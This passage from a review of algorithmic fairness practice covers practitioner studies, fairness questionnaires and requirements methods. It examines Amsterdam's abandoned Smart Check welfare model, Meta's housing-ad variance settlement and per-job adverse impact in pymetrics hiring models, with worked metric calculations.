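*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. Researchers at the time focused on removing bias from algorithms, while product teams wanted help with collecting better data and auditing systems when they had little demographic information.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied 33 practitioners in ten teams at three companies. The teams were designing disaggregated evaluations, which measure a system's performance separately for each group. They had little contact with domain experts or the people directly affected, and business pressures led them to put customers before marginalised groups.

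Fairness has since become a more familiar topic. One of the computer scientists in Fahimi and colleagues' study remembered searching online for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair. By 2022, another faced more papers on the subject than anyone could read. Companies had also become more interested because they expected regulation. One insurer wanted to be ready for new laws and perhaps influence them, though it did not necessarily think its risk models were unfair.

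Teams also have new problems. Some of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed worried about AI-generated images in their data or unpredictable language models. Many older problems remain, including poor data and unclear definitions. It is hard to say whether practice has improved overall, because the studies had different kinds of participants and used different questions.

Researchers have also become more cautious about disaggregated evaluations. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represent a population with real disparities. For instance, in Hedden's coin example, the best possible predictor still made more errors in one room than in the other. A team should therefore find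 out why performance differs before trying to equalise it.

### The loan complaint in a decision tree

Decision trees and questionnaires guide teams to a metric through a series of questions. *AI-fairness* (Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues, 2025) proposes FairBridge, a questionnaire system in which each answer can determine the next question. Experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write the questions. The managers responsible for an AI system answer them, using calculations from the developers.

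The paper includes a short sample branch for a team that has data but no model yet. The table takes the bank through it.

| Question | The bank's answer | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What do you already have? | Data only | Whether to predict repayment at all, or offer longer loans instead |
| Which dataset? | Past loan applications | People whom a branch discouraged from applying |
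| Which attributes in the data are sensitive? | Ethnic origin | Anything the bank did not record |
| Which notion of fairness? | Separation, the family that includes equalized odds | Individual and procedural fairness, which are not among the four options |
| Which metric? | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity, which the list does not name |
| Which disparities need correcting? | Unclear | How large a gap is acceptable |

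At the last question, the bank can't check equal opportunity because no model has approved anyone yet. Checking its loan officers' past decisions instead wouldn't help, because the only people the bank knows repaid are people it approved. The approval rate among known repayers is therefore 100% in both groups, and the bank would pass automatically.

Suppose the bank instead chooses demographic parity, which can be calculated from the data alone. If it knew who would repay, it would find that 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B would. A program that checks for equal rates would report a 20-point gap, and the bank might then alter the data to remove it. Altering the data could be right if the records leave out Group B's informal loans. But if the gap is real, a model trained on the altered data may approve people who will default. The choice of metric depends on whether the gap is real, which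 the sample questions don't cover.

The developers also keep much of their influence. They can write programs that recommend or discourage answers, preselect one, or remove options. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the disparate impact ratio to help a manager answer whether a system will discriminate by race. The ratio is 0.79 for the lending system in the original example, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 would suggest "yes", while one based on equal opportunity would suggest "no". The manager gives the final answer, but the developer chooses the metric behind the suggestion.

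Ciatto and colleagues describe the branch as simplified and incomplete, and experts could add questions about tolerances and the accuracy of the records. The researchers also recommend surveys and focus groups with affected people, but leave the precise method of choosing stakeholders outside the paper's scope. Adding questions would not answer the objection that no fixed set of rules leads from the facts to a legal result, but they do not promise full legal compliance. They had not fully built FairBridge when they wrote the paper, and report no user tests.

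### Requirements methods, checklists and standards

A requirements method can start from what fairness means rather than from the available data. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020) takes this approach using organizational justice, the theory that also helped structure the results of the Kiva workshops. Lazo's "fairness tree" has four branches: outcomes, process, information and the treatment of people. These divide into 36 norms, which designers turn into software requirements.

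For the loan complaint, the information branch might lead to a requirement that the bank tell every refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal within five days. This requirement is as easy to check as an approval rate, but a tree that leads only to group metrics would never produce it.

Lazo tested a prototype with 12 people, who designed and audited a hypothetical loan system. They specified an average of 3.75 requirements and found the prototype useful, especially for reflecting on fairness. Their ratings of its usefulness fell as they moved through the tasks, which suggests it helped more with the early steps than the later ones. The ratings don't measure whether the resulting designs were fairer.

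Checklists are simpler. Researchers who designed one with 48 practitioners found that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support employees who were pushing for fairness on their own. If a checklist doesn't fit the way people work, they may tick the boxes and do little else.

Two more formal procedures cover the whole assessment. Under Veritas, a methodology that Singapore's financial regulator worked on with banks and technology firms, a financial institution states what a system is for, identifies who might be at a systematic disadvantage, measures that disadvantage and justifies the use of personal attributes. Organisations following IEEE 7003-2024, an international engineering association's standard on algorithmic bias, identify stakeholders and keep a "bias profile", much as they would under the draft European standard. Either procedure could help an outsider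 see how a lender chose its criterion, but the lender would still have to decide which disadvantages it could justify.

Researchers could test any of these aids by giving the same case to teams with and without it, then asking affected people to assess the criteria. The Zurich experiment on job coaching came closest to such a test, but it did not show that the students who answered guiding questions chose better.

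### What people say about their own work

Nearly all the evidence about development teams comes from their own accounts. Fahimi and colleagues warn that interviews capture "retrospective rationalizations". A developer who picked equal opportunity because a toolkit offered it may later give a principled reason and sincerely believe it.

Interviewers can influence the answers too. Boufaied and colleagues explained fairness, with examples, to interviewees who didn't know the term. The interviewee who had equated fairness with accuracy then gave fuller answers, so the study may overstate how much some participants thought about fairness at work. None of the 26 participants was willing to be contacted again to check the researchers' interpretation.

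Public employees may be especially guarded. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) describes 27 interviews, mostly with public servants and contractors, and reports that it is difficult to record people discussing sensitive government work. Without recordings, other researchers can't check whether the interviewers' notes are accurate.

Interviews with practitioners are the best of these sources on practices, such as who makes a decision and when. They can also provide facts about the context, such as budgets and missing data. They are weak evidence about which outcomes matter to decision subjects, because developers and managers can only guess at this.

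Project records can help correct faulty memories. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of one public-sector machine-learning system, reconstructed 17 episodes in the system's development from project documents and other materials, then used them in interviews with the six people most involved, including two political scientists. A similar study of a lender could show whether the team chose equal opportunity before or after it saw the approval rates.

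## Deployed systems: Amsterdam's welfare checks and Meta's advertisements

Amsterdam has opened its records of a system that it built, tried on real welfare applicants and then abandoned. The records cover the choice of a fairness criterion and what happened once the system was in use.

When Amsterdam residents apply for welfare, a caseworker decides which applications to pass to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit people's homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to take over this selection. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications they investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of reporting by three news organisations, says that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

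### Choosing the false positive share

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The final version left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can stand in for ethnic origin. The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

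Officials chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. They reasoned that needless investigations harm people, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They also considered the false discovery rate, which is the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone flagged, but thought it concerned efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports does not say how small a gap between groups the city would have accepted.

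### The Participation Council's advice

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It objected to features such as year of birth, because the city would be treating a person's age as a sign of fraud. It considered the project disproportionate, since the city would process a lot of personal data although only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

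The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. Its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the development of Smart Check. But the Council had asked the city to end the project, and the city responded mainly to the part of the advice that engineers could act on, although removing age doesn't make the checks proportionate.

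The city reasonably answered the concern about proportionality by saying that a good model would lead to fewer investigations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another benefits scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. Elected members of the city council had even less influence, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The Participation Council closed in 2024.

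### What the first model did

The city tested its first model in May 2022. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, including 177 who did not need investigating. For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, including 137 who did not need investigating.

| Metric | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
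| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three metrics and against Dutch applicants by the last. The gap is 4 percentage points in the false positive share but 18 in the false positive rate, so it matters which one people mean. Lighthouse Reports defines both correctly. Later, however, it describes the city's progress in terms of the rate, even though the city had chosen the share.

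The two metrics differ so much because the groups' base rates differ. Dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of applicants who did not need investigating, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. City staff judged the other 60% and 47% worth investigating, far more than the 7% or so of beneficiaries that caseworkers flagged in everyday work.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

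### Reweighting the data

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 investigation-worthy people. The remaining Western cases count as 0.83 each, and the remaining non-Western cases as 1.25. The model is then less likely to rely on features that correlate with nationality.

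On the test data, this almost removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and claims that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That claim is stronger than the impossibility results, which prove only that certain gaps can't all be zero at once.

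The first model's figures provide a counterexample to the claimed guarantee. Suppose the city had held a lottery to cancel 100 of every 530 investigations of non-Dutch applicants. The gap in the share flagged would fall from 18 points to 8, the gap in false positive share from 4.0 to 0.6, and the gap in false positive rate from 18 to 10. The false discovery rate would stay the same on average, because a lottery cancels justified and unjustified investigations in proportion to their numbers. No gap in the table would grow, though a lottery only for non-Dutch applicants would be hard to defend in court.

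The city's chosen metric is compatible with two of the others. A model could flag 346 of every 1,000 people in each group, 137 of them wrongly. The groups would then have the same false positive share, the same share flagged and the same false discovery rate, despite their different base rates. But the false positive rate would be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. An applicant who had made no mistake would therefore be more likely to be flagged if she were not Dutch, even though the city had met its own criterion.

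### Two accounts of the pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The city's project summary and Lighthouse Reports give different accounts of what happened.

| | City's project summary | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, and hardly any better at finding applications that needed one |
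| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch |

The city's entry for *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates, April to July. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it uses the city's own counts from the pilot data, while the summary gives no figures. The exact percentages are less certain because the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

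The journalists could be right about how the model was biased during the pilot, and the city could also be right that it could not tell whether the pattern would last. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 16% of the time. If the pilot wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

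Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, which probably made the cut-off of 0.56 too low. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Staff also decide which flags count as wrong, so their biases could have affected the result.

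In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, though no pilot of 1,600 applications could have provided that certainty. De Koning's team wanted about another year of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping because the city had not shown that Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply instead.

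After spending roughly €535,000, the city went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. In a more useful trial, the model and the caseworkers would have assessed the same applications separately, and investigators would not have known which had flagged each one. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two.

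### A legal claim becomes a number

Unlike Amsterdam, which chose its own criterion, Meta accepted one to settle a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta had violated the Fair Housing Act because Facebook's software used characteristics such as race and sex to help determine who saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and to build a Variance Reduction System. The settlement was binding, unlike the Dutch and French decisions on Facebook's job advertisements.

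The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The actual audience consists of the eligible users to whom Meta showed the housing advertisement. The comparison counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears on someone's screen. Let e be a group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and d its share of the impressions of this advertisement. Then

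variance = ½ Σ |e − d|

where the sum covers every group. This is different from the variance that statisticians calculate. It is roughly the share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match.

Suppose the eligible shares are 15% for black users, 20% for Hispanic users, 55% for white users and 10% for others, and the advertisement's shares are 9%, 18%, 63% and 10%. The differences are 6, 2, 8 and 0 points, so the variance is 8%. That is within the settlement's 10% limit, although black users received only three-fifths of their eligible share. Meta could also hide an advertisement from everyone in a group with 8% of the eligible impressions and stay within the limit.

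Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system reduces the variance. Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each chance to appear. An advertisement's value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. For example, a bid of $4, a 2% chance and a quality score of 0.01 give a value of 0.09, which loses to a rival worth 0.10. If the advertisement has been reaching too few women, the system might multiply its bid by 1.2 for a user likely to reduce the gap, which would raise its value to 0.106 and win the auction.

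The system doesn't receive an individual user's sex or race. Meta measures the variance for whole audiences, using the sex that people enter in their profiles and race estimated from surnames and postal areas.

### Meeting the targets

In January 2023, the two sides told the court what share of housing advertisements had to stay within each limit. The table gives the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, from the U.S. Department of Justice's letter (2023), and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

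| Limit on variance | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The letter does not explain these numbers. Under the settlement, Meta tested its system for months and then proposed targets to the government, so the targets probably reflect what the system could achieve as well as what the law might require. They also allow serious disparities. Under the final target, nearly one advertisement in five could have a variance for race above 10%, with no upper limit.

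Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the government approved the choice. For the 2024 report, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same percentages. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data, where the results depended partly on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Meta left out some impressions, such as those where it didn't know the user's area, but Guidehouse concluded that these were too few to change the outcome. The checks are good evidence that Meta did the agreed calculation correctly, but weaker evidence about the advertisements themselves, because Guidehouse relied on Meta's totals and ran no test campaigns.

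### More equal impressions, fewer people reached

Meta can meet the targets without showing a housing advertisement to anyone new. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and an advertisement reaches 600 men and 400 women once each. The variance is 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by showing the advertisement a second time to 200 of those women, or by showing it to 200 fewer men, which is another case of levelling down.

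The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, regardless of its number of impressions. If 92 advertisements with 2,000 impressions each stay within the 10% limit for sex and eight with a million each exceed it, Meta meets the final target of 91.7%, even though the 92 account for only about 2% of the impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement's terms allow all of this, but they don't show that Meta took advantage of it.

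The researchers did measure the system's effect on cost, by running pairs of campaigns for the same real advertisement, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers also tried to make delivery fairer by splitting the advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

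The targets cover only sex and estimated race, although the Fair Housing Act also protects people on grounds such as disability, religion and having children. The settlement also gave people looking for homes no role in setting or checking the targets. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which advertisements about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's estimate of what is relevant to them. A user could then ask for housing advertisements even if the software would not have predicted that she wanted them.

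Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. The settlement, the court's oversight and Meta's duty to report were all due to end on 27 June 2026. There seems to be no public account of whether Meta has kept the system running since then. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policies, recorded in September that Meta still had special rules for housing advertisements, but this doesn't show that the system was still running. If Meta did switch it off, outsiders would have trouble noticing without running new test campaigns.

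### Passing overall and failing job by job

Meta's targets at least apply to each advertisement separately, whereas an audit of hiring software may combine results from hundreds of jobs and so hide discrimination in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from people chosen at random from the pymetrics database.

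Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They also corrected for the false positives expected when testing hundreds of positions.

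They found adverse impact on black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%). These positions received about a quarter of all applications from black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

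Disparities in different jobs can cancel out, like those in the two university departments that favoured different sexes. A tool might favour black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs, and still look balanced overall. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, describes roughly this pattern in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

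Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately, while New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. Their recommendation fits US employment law, which judges discrimination job by job. But a separate audit needs enough applicants for each position, and the researchers could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on black applicants. An auditor should therefore report both the results for each position and the combined result.

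About 60% of applicants had not given their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected, which seems right. The percentages are less certain, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and did not follow them to the final hiring decision, so an employer might still be able to justify its model.

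Among people of all races who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% every time. If the models had rejected applicants for each position independently at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would have been rejected all ten times. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, but the models also reused the same game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared a model. An audit that compares only racial groups would miss people who are repeatedly rejected for the same reason.

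### What single cases can show

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. The hiring study shows that a vendor can pass the four-fifths rule overall and fail it for particular jobs, but not that this is common among vendors that screen applicants using résumés instead of games. Amsterdam's case shows that a correction can work on test data and fail in use, but not that every such system will fail. The city also can't tell how much of the failure the reweighting caused, because the applicants and the way of working changed too.

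The cases researchers can study may also be unusual. Amsterdam tested its model for bias and promptly released its records when journalists asked for them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Meta published its results because a court settlement required it to. Organisations that neither test their systems nor face a lawsuit leave much less evidence, and their systems could well be worse.

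Deployed systems provide the best evidence about context, such as how staff and advertisers' budgets affect the results, and about practices, such as who has the power to stop a project. They can also reveal affected groups that designers did not think to check, such as parents in Amsterdam. They help much less in deciding which outcomes matter. Amsterdam's records show how far the false positive share and the false positive rate can diverge, but a city still has to decide which to equalise.
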